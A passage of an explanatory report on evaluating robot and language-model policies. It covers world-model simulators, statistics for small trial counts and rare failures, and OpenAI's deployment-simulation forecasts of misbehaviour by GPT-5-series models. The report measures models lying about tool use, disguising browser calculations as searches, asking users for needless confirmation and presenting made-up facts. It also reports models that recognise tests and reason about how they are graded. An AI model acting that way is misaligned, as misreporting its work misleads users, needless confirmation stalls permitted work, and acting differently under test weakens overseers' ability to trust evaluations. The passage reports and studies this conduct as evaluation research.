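SuSIE ranked first of the six policies at closing the drawer in simulation, but fourth in reality. A laboratory that chose by simulation would have picked a policy that succeeded 26% of the time over one that succeeded 98% of the time. The simulation's errors differed between policies, as can also happen when policies are ranked from logs.

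*AutoEval* automates the real test. A trained classifier judges each attempt, and a second policy puts the objects back. One station ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours with three human interventions. This saves a lot of labour, but the untested policy still has to run on real hardware.

### Video models in place of the real world

Conventional simulators take a lot of work to build for each new scene, and they handle cloth and liquids poorly. A newer approach uses a world model, a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would see after each action. Many of these models start from a general video generator, unlike the learned environments described earlier, which are fitted to logged data from a single problem.

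Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to test robot policies in simulation in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The policy receives the opening images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and an instruction, such as to put some grapes in a box. It plans its next movements, Veo generates video of the predicted result, and the policy plans again from the generated images. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

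The team tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 real trials in the whole study. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. A laboratory could therefore use it to choose a policy, but not to find out how often that policy works.

The team also edited the opening images to create scenes that the policies had not met. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that stray soft toys would do the least harm, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. To score such orderings, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

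$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Here R is the real success rate, and the last factor is 1 if two conditions are in the wrong order and 0 if they are in the right one. The penalty for swapping two conditions therefore grows with the gap between their real success rates. Veo's score was 0.06, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates, but both figures are based on only a handful of conditions.

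Some of the most useful results were single failures. In one edited scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. A careful real trial can confirm each predicted failure, so Veo can be useful for this even if it isn't accurate on average. A simulated run without failures is weaker evidence, because Veo had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

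### Imagined successes

Veo underestimated the policies, but other world models overestimate them, which is more dangerous. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a baseline model overstated success rates, most clearly for weak policies, because its videos showed tasks being completed even after failed grasps.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias directly in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took recorded actions that had completed a task, altered them, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. A world model with standard training scored 484 of these failures and gave 80% of them more than 0.5, the team's threshold for predicting success.

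Xu and colleagues suggest that models score failures as successes because a model trained on only one action for each situation can fit every outcome without learning how a different action would have changed it. When they trained models on the altered actions and their true outcomes, the share of failures scored as successes fell to between 30% and 43%. In tests with a real arm moving a cup, it fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30 for one retrained model and 12 of 30 for another.

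A model can also become less optimistic simply by predicting failure more often. In the main simulated tests, one retrained model scored 38% of successful runs as failures, up from 31%. On a harder group of tasks, the models scored only 2.5% of failures as successes before and after the new training, but they also scored about 99% of successes as failures.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' simulated scores and a real-world leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies. These correlations don't show that the predicted rates are right, because correlation ignores any error that shifts or scales all the scores alike.

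The second of these studies also gave its world model the action sequence from each policy's session, so the policy couldn't react to the generated images. If those actions come from a real run, an evaluator has to run the policy first. *ProWorld* (2026) lets the policy react and reports a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

Averages over many tasks can hide large errors on individual ones. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models by comparing five policies within each of 20 tasks. It took the true results from a conventional simulator, so its figures don't account for how that simulator differs from reality. The average within-task correlation with those results was 0.597 for the best model and below 0.3 for the other six. Running the simulator a second time gave 0.942, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

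Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. One policy always succeeded at a task when a bottle was turned to −60° and always failed at −80°. Four of the seven models predicted that it would do better at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, the models underestimated the difference in performance in 95% of comparisons, so a developer who relied on them would think the policy much more robust than it is.

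### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

An evaluator who can afford some real trials can measure a simulator's bias and remove it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. The evaluator draws n + N scenes at random, simulates the policy in all of them, and also runs the real robot in n of them. With F for a simulated result and Y for a real one, the estimate is

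$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}F_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)$$

This resembles the doubly robust estimator, with the simulator as the model, but it needs no importance weights because the real trials use the target policy.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The laboratory also runs the real robot in 50 of those scenes. It succeeds in 34 of them, while the simulated robot succeeds in 41. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 7 scenes in 50, or 14 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 66%. This is slightly below the real robot's 68% because the simulated robot did better in these 50 scenes (82%) than in all 1,000 (80%), which suggests that the 50 were a little easier than usual.

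With plenty of simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences Y − F. If σ stands for the spread of each kind of result and ρ for their correlation, the variance of a difference is

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_F^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F$$

Using the simulator helps only if this is smaller than σ_Y², the variance of the real results alone. When real and simulated results vary equally, that requires a correlation ρ above 0.5.

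Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that had to pick up toy kitchen items and other objects. They combined 60 paired results with hundreds of additional simulations:

| Policy | Starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 5 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose | 4 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose | 3 of the same 4 | −0.05 | None |

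For the first policy, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Each of the policy's 60 real results was an average over five starting positions, so the results required 300 robot runs.

The last two rows describe the same policy in the same simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others in both simulation and reality, and this difference produced most of the correlation. Once the team left that position out, the simulator could not predict which objects would cause trouble. The saving therefore depends on the mix of test scenes as well as the simulator, so an evaluator can't assume a good correlation in one set of scenes will hold in another.

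SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials and any simulator, however poor, provided that the real and simulated scenes are random draws from the same population. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from a library of 3D models. If library objects are easier to grasp than real ones, the estimate will be too high.

Later methods relax some of these requirements. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) have the evaluator place a mathematical bet on each real result before seeing it, guided by a bank of simulators. The resulting interval is valid with any set of simulators, and the evaluator can stop testing at any time. *X4Val* (2026) uses simulated results that have no matching real trial. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note that recent methods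 for combining real and simulated trials don't address comparing two policies.

All these corrections require running the new policy in the real world. This carries little risk when the worst outcome is a dropped toy, but in sepsis treatment the paired trials would test the policy on patients, which would make them a clinical trial.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Many kinds of misbehaviour by a language model are visible in a single reply. If a model claims to have finished a task that it hasn't done, an evaluator can see this without knowing how the user responded. OpenAI's deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested on ChatGPT conversations, takes advantage of this. It has five steps:

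1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

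The new model replies to situations taken from the log, and the grader scores each reply, which gives something like a reward. The evaluator can grade the new replies directly, without the reweighting or prediction needed in the clinic.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses cases where that reply angers the user or encourages them to ask for something worse. In preliminary experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The conversations also come from people who were using the old model, and a more capable model may attract different requests.

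The grader was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each of 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest cover forms of dishonesty. Both the forecast and the later measurement rely on this grader, so agreement between them doesn't show that its grades are correct. If it misses a subtle kind of lie before the release, it will probably miss it afterwards too.

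### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user messages selected because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

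Three of the selected prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts drew no violations from any model and so could not predict a change. In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less, the simulation was right 8 times and the selected prompts 9 times, hardly better than chance.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, next to the real rates for it and its predecessor, per 100,000 replies:

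| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the kind of lying in the first row would triple, which is impressive. In the last two rows, it predicted a fall, but the rate rose.

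An evaluator could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already a good estimate and the simulation adds errors of its own, but nobody knows before the release which categories will change.

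For the same reason, the study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases, is weak evidence that the simulation forecasts well. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 using the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

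Williams and colleagues also improved their system after GPT-5.4's release and revised their forecasts for it, although they had not yet looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or estimates from the selected prompts (p = 0.13).

The largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common in reality as forecast. To find the cause, the team gave GPT-5.4 its own real conversations and had it write the replies again. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any difference from the model's real behaviour had to come from the test setup. Most of the large errors came from there. With a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in the software that generated the replies,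 and say they have since fixed it.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded only once, and in hindsight. It would have found the calculator trick, which GPT-5.1 was the first model to use, in a simulation of that model's release. The trick is fairly common, and the search would miss any failure too rare to appear in the sampled conversations.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases. An independent auditor could therefore learn something from public chats, but much less than OpenAI can from its own data.

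### Agents that use tools

An evaluator can judge from a single reply whether an agent lied, but an agent that writes software may take hundreds of actions before it finishes, such as reading a file, running a program, and trying again after an error. Each result depends on the state of files and services outside the conversation, so the evaluator again needs to know what would have happened after actions that nobody took.

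Rebuilding that outside state exactly is often impossible, and connecting the new agent to live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model invent the response to each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent.

Without further help, the invented responses were unconvincing. The team therefore gave the simulating model four sources of information:

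- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response if the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another language model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four sources. A judge that can't tell the difference will be wrong half the time, so 49.5% is about as good as the test allows.

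The test still measures only whether the responses look real to a language model. A simulated program could give a realistic report that a command succeeded when the command would really have deleted the wrong folder. There is also a coverage problem, because the original session helps least when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, which is when an evaluator most needs to know what would happen. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had with real ones. This supports simulating tools for an agent that behaves like the old one, but it is weaker evidence about a new agent.

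### When a model can tell that it is a test

Realism also matters because an agent may act differently in a test. A policy's actions depend on what it observes, and a language model's input can include signs that a task is a test. The test then measures behaviour only in situations that look like tests, which is another failure of coverage because the situations in deployment are different.

The error can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model that expects to be graded may behave unusually well, while one that recognises a simulation may behave worse than it would in reality. Two models may have behaved worse for this reason in Anthropic's reconstructions of its security incidents.

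To check how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its written reasoning included obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the mislabelled real conversations came from users who were testing the model informally or wanted help with school assignments.

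The team also examined the model's reasoning. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model reasoned about how it was being checked or graded in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On this measure and two others, the rates in deployment simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Deployment simulation has this clear advantage over conventional tests because it uses messages that real people wrote.

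Two of these three measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions, so they miss cases where it notices a test but doesn't mention it. The classification test doesn't have this problem, but it shows only whether a model can recognize a test when asked.

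## Drawing conclusions from a few dozen real trials

Once logs or simulations suggest that a policy is tolerable, a laboratory may be able to run it for real, though perhaps only a few dozen times. Live trials need no importance weights or model of the environment, so if they resemble the policy's eventual use, the main remaining problem is chance. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) that roboticists often report a success rate from fewer than 50 runs, and that such figures are hard to interpret.

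Many of the robots in this section learned by imitating human demonstrations instead of from rewards. The statistical tests use only the trial results, so they work equally well for reinforcement learning.

### What ten trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit this result. Its lower end is the rate at which a robot would succeed 8 or more times in only 2.5% of such tests. For k successes in n trials, this rate p solves

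$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The upper end is the rate at which 8 or fewer successes would be equally unlikely. Two approximations are also common. One is the usual error bar, which assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve. The other is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot-training results based on ten trials each:

| Result | Usual error bar | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
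|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% | 66% to 90% |

If an agent succeeds in ten out of ten attempts, the usual error bar has zero width, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are usually far too small when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred questions.

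Exact intervals are instead too cautious. Because successes come in whole numbers, the interval usually contains the true rate more often than the stated 95% of the time. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the ordinary 95% lower confidence bound is 49%, while theirs falls between 49% and 61%, depending on the random number. No valid bound is tighter on average, but two laboratories with identical results may report different figures.

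Now suppose a second robot succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the policies are equally good, the 14 successes are spread at random over the 20 trials, and the probability that the first robot gets at least 8 of them is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{6}+\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{5}+\binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{20}{14}}=\frac{12{,}180}{38{,}760}\approx 0.31$$

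Chance alone would therefore put the first robot this far ahead in nearly one test out of three. For this probability to fall below 0.05, the second robot would have to succeed no more than 3 times. With 50 trials per robot, the same success rates (40 successes against 30) give a probability of 0.024.

### Why stopping at a good moment breaks an ordinary test

An ordinary test keeps its 5% error rate only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. A laboratory that sees 8 successes against 6, runs a few more trials and tests again will exceed that rate. The observed gap between two equally good policies fluctuates as results come in, and someone who checks repeatedly can stop when it happens to be wide. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the error rate from 5% to about 19%.

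*AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, showed how checking results continually and stopping at the first favourable moment can produce false claims. It used results from two-player poker, adjusted so that the true effect was zero. Stopping this way led to a false claim in 61% of 2,000 tests, and half of those claims came within 59 hands.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks of the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains one family of these tests through betting. A bettor starts with one dollar and, before each trial, bets that the new policy will do better than the old one. If the new policy isn't better, the odds never favour the bettor, so the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20, however many trials are run. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and declare the new policy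 better when the bettor's total reaches $20.

### STEP

A test that stays valid over any number of trials is more cautious than necessary for a laboratory that can run only 50. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder and colleagues present STEP, a sequential test for which the evaluator chooses an error rate and a maximum number of rounds in advance. In each round, the evaluator runs the old policy and the new policy once. STEP needs only the number of rounds so far and the number of successes for each policy.

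Before the first round, a computer works out what the evaluator should do for every possible combination of success counts: stop and declare the new policy better, stop and declare it worse, or continue the test. After 20 rounds, for example, 20 successes against 5 would end the test, while 12 against 11 would not.

These stopping regions must rarely favour a new policy that is no better than the old one. The hardest case is a pair of policies with the same success rate, p, which nobody knows. Two policies that each succeed half the time will produce larger gaps by chance than two that each succeed 95% of the time, so a rule that is safe for one p may be unsafe for another. STEP checks about 100 values of p between 0 and 1. For each, it calculates the chance of reaching every combination of counts without having stopped earlier. It then makes the stopping region as large as possible while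 keeping, for every p and every round n,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{p,p}\big(\text{new policy declared better by round } n\big)\;\le\;\alpha\,\frac{n}{N_{\max}}$$

Here α is the permitted error rate and N_max is the maximum number of rounds. With α = 5% and 50 rounds, the permitted risk grows by 0.1 percentage points per round. This allows early decisions when the difference is obvious and keeps some of the permitted risk for close comparisons.

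If the last round ends without a decision, STEP abstains. This means the evidence was too weak to distinguish the policies, not that they are equally good.

Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two other sequential tests, SAVI, which uses bets, and Lai, which relies on a large-sample approximation. They collected all the trials first and then calculated when each test would have stopped:

| Task | Success rates | Trials per policy | SAVI stops at | Lai stops at | STEP stops at |
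|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision | No decision | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 192 | 125 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 329 | 417 | 225 |

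The study's headline saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests. Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 for SAVI and 578 for Lai, and most of the advantage came from the cube-stacking task. On the real robots, STEP was about as fast as the others. For the towel and spill tasks, all three tests would have saved more than half of the planned trials, so that saving came from testing sequentially rather than from STEP in particular.

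Allowing for a longer test delays stopping only slightly. With a maximum of 500 rounds instead of 50, STEP would have stopped at 23 rounds for the towel instead of 19.

If the true success rates on the carrot task were 68% and 76%, even an ideal test designed with both rates known in advance would need about 200 trials per policy for a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and about 500 for a chance of roughly 80%. A few dozen trials can reveal a large improvement but will usually miss an improvement of eight percentage points.

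Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because a test is more likely to stop during a lucky streak. A laboratory that needs to know how much better the new policy is should run more trials after the decision.

### Scores that give partial credit

A robot that completes seven of eight steps has failed, and so has one that never moves. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder and colleagues present N-SCORE, a sequential test that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It keeps track of a bettor's winnings, X, which start at 1 and change after each round:

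$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big]$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is the fraction of the winnings at stake, chosen using earlier rounds only. The new policy counts as better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If the bettor stakes everything each time, five complete wins in a row are enough, but one complete loss leaves nothing to bet with. Staking half requires eight complete wins in a row, but a complete loss takes only half of the winnings. As results come in, N-SCORE adjusts the stake to make the winnings grow as fast as possible.

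Snyder and colleagues applied the test to results from an earlier robotics study, which compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task. The graded scores had six to eight levels. These are the total numbers of trials needed for five simulated tasks and five real ones, counting the full number wherever a test reached no decision:

| Setting | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
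|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

With graded scores, N-SCORE therefore needed 70% fewer trials than the fixed number in simulation and 43% fewer on real robots. Most of the gain over STEP came from the graded scores, since an existing betting test that used them did about as well, needing 604 trials in simulation and 260 on real robots.

But partial credit measures average progress rather than how often a policy finishes the task. A policy that always completes 90% of a task but never finishes it will score higher on average than one that finishes 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The second policy is better for a robot that has to deliver medicine.

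The error rate is also easy to misread. The paper's main theorem is worded as a limit on the chance that a declared improvement is false, but its proof limits the chance that the test will declare a policy better when it is not. Suppose only 10 of a laboratory's 100 new policies are real improvements, and the test detects 8 of them. With a 5% error rate, it could also approve 4 or 5 of the other 90, so about a third of the announced improvements would be false.

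### Choosing which policy to run next

Ten candidate policies make 45 pairs to compare. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among the pairs leaves about 0.1% for each, so every comparison needs more trials. Once the test has settled a pair, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) transfers that pair's share of the permitted error to the undecided pairs. It also chooses which policy to run next. On four policies from RoboArena, a project that collects real-robot trials from many laboratories, it needed about half as many trials as equal division.

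AnyRank can return a partial ranking whenever the evaluator stops. After 5,106 trials of seven RoboArena policies, it still could not rank the top five against each other. Leaderboard methods that always produce a complete ranking ordered those five anyway, and the order changed as more data arrived.

Offline estimates can help evaluators choose which candidates to test when trials are scarce. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen et al., 2021) introduced a method that treats each offline estimate as a first, noisy measurement of a policy's value. The method also assumes that policies which choose similar actions in the logged situations have similar values. A trial of one policy therefore changes the estimates for similar policies, so the number of trials needed depends more on the variety of candidates than on their number.

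After each trial, the method calculates an estimated value m_k and a variance Σ_kk for every candidate k. The next trial goes to the candidate with the highest

$$u_k=m_k+\sqrt{\beta\,\Sigma_{kk}}$$

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. A policy can earn a trial because it looks good or because little is known about it.

In simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 candidate policies, this method more than halved the regret of relying on offline estimates alone in fewer than 100 trials. It also improved on the offline choice among real block-stacking policies, but the offline ranking there was already very good. The improvement took up to 200 evaluations of five stacking attempts each, far more than a few dozen runs.

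Konyushkova and colleagues found that some offline estimators were so inaccurate that ignoring them might have worked better. AnyRank can also use earlier estimates, but only to set the initial division of the permitted error and guide the choice of trials. Poor estimates may therefore waste trials but can't invalidate the ranking. Even good estimates may save few trials. In a towel-folding test, a video model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance but reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

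The number of policies a laboratory can try also affects how it should train them. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, compared training methods by the expected best result from trying a given number of randomly chosen policies. On a simulated hopping robot, imitating the logged behaviour did best when only a few policies could be tried. An offline reinforcement-learning algorithm called CQL had a higher best score (2,832 compared with 2,179), but finding it meant trying 30 versions. These figures assume that trying a policy reveals its true value, which a handful of trials would not do.

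### Training a policy to be easy to test

Deshmukh and colleagues change the policy instead of the test. Their evaluation-aware reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn high rewards and also to behave so that a few short scenarios predict its value accurately. Write V_π(s) for the average total reward from starting situation s and V̂(s) for the prediction. Training seeks the policy that maximises

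$$V(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(V_\pi(s)-\hat V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

where β now sets the importance of accurate prediction. In most of the experiments, a neural network received the results of five runs from fixed starting situations, each lasting 10 or 25 decisions, and predicted the policy's value from other situations.

If the predictor stays fixed, increasing β cannot raise the policy's value and may lower it, because the policy may lose good behaviour that is hard to predict. Training the predictor alongside the policy avoided most of this reduction. On three simulated robots, the policies received about as much reward as ordinary ones or slightly more. Compared with the best established estimator applied to an ordinary policy, the prediction error was 21% lower on one robot, 61% lower on another and 4% higher on the third.

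The short scenarios don't have to match deployment exactly. In a navigation task, the policy would have to avoid obstacles in deployment, but it was assessed in an open field where each step was twice as long. The predictor's average error was 1.65, compared with 1.97 for the best established estimator on the same policy.

However, the predictor learned to interpret the scenarios using data from policies running in the deployment environment throughout training. In the simpler games, each update used 6,400 decisions from that environment and only 50 from the assessment scenarios. A hospital can't provide that deployment experience, so it would have to train the policy and predictor in a simulator. Five short scenarios could then show how well the policy does in the simulator, but not whether the simulator resembles the hospital.

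### Trials unlike deployment

In the spill-cleaning test, the same policy succeeded 80% of the time with a white towel and a short blue mug, but only 28% of the time with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The exact confidence interval for 40 successes in 50 trials runs from 66% to 90%. This is a reasonable estimate for the familiar objects, but more trials with them would only have narrowed the interval, without revealing the lower success rate with the new ones.

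The familiar trials consisted of ten starting arrangements, each repeated five times, but the interval is calculated as if they were 50 independent draws. If the arrangement largely determines whether the robot succeeds, the effective sample size for predicting success on new arrangements is closer to ten than to 50.

Conditions can also change during a test. If a laboratory runs the old policy in daylight and the new one after sunset, a camera-guided robot may do worse with the new policy just because of the light. Snyder and colleagues randomised the order of their trials so that changes in the light or wear on the robot would affect both policies alike. This makes the comparison fair in the laboratory, but the results may not hold in a home, where conditions are different.

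Vincent and colleagues recommend testing a policy directly in the new setting, because people are often bad at predicting which changes will make it perform worse. A laboratory can test a policy on a different mug or towel, but a hospital cannot run trials in advance on next winter's patients.

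## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

A robot that succeeds in all 50 of its trials may still have a failure rate near 6%, since a robot that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of a perfect score. In general, when n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show that its fatality rate is below a given level.

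*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that a result of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a test detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The bound falls slowly as trials accumulate. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between language models that are right 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. Supporting the first figure takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting the second takes about 300,000.

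Even very large tests can miss a failure that matters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such failures, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100 of them.

### Why a good average can hide a disaster

A test in which no disaster occurs can't accurately estimate a policy's value, because that value depends partly on rare disasters. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that considers one accident to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. Suppose a car earns 1 point per mile, loses 100 million points per accident, and has one accident every 50 million miles. The value of its policy is then −1 point per mile, so the company should not release the car.

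A test of 1 million miles has a 98% chance of containing no accident, in which case the car averages 1 point per mile, the same as a car that never crashes. If the test contains one accident, the average is −99 points per mile. Neither average is close to the true value.

Giving failures a smaller penalty makes the average easier to estimate but less useful. If a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs scores 0.999 and one that fails once in 100,000 scores 0.99999. Training on such scores does little to remove the remaining rare failures. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of one agent, saved at intervals during training, and found that later versions were not always more reliable.

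Evaluators have two main ways to study failures this rare. They can test more often in situations where the agent is likely to fail and correct their estimate for that bias, or they can measure how close the agent comes to failing in a small sample of tests and extrapolate to a larger one.

### Steering the tests and correcting for it

To steer the tests, an evaluator needs to know where failures are likely, which is hard to learn from an agent that almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind learned this from weaker versions of the same agent. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, but earlier versions fell much more often during training. The team used the existing training records to fit a neural network that predicts the chance of failure, f(x), from a starting situation x, such as the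 humanoid's initial pose.

To find a failure, the evaluator draws thousands of starting situations, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate how often failures occur, the evaluator draws situations as they would arise in ordinary use, but keeps each one with probability √f(x). The estimate from n tests is

$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}}$$

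where C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over ordinary situations. The factor Z/√f(x) is an importance weight, applied here to starting situations instead of actions. If the predictor is exact, the square root gives the most precise estimate.

Suppose a simulated car crashes on 1 in 100 hard tracks and 1 in a million easy ones, and 1% of tracks are hard. Its overall crash rate is about 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would probably contain no crash. With an exact predictor, about half of the steered tests use hard tracks, so 1,000 steered tests produce about five crashes. Each counts as 0.02 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is still about 1 in 10,000.

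Uesato and colleagues compared steered and ordinary testing on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car:

| Task | Agent | Ordinary runs | Steered runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three | Racing car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
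| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

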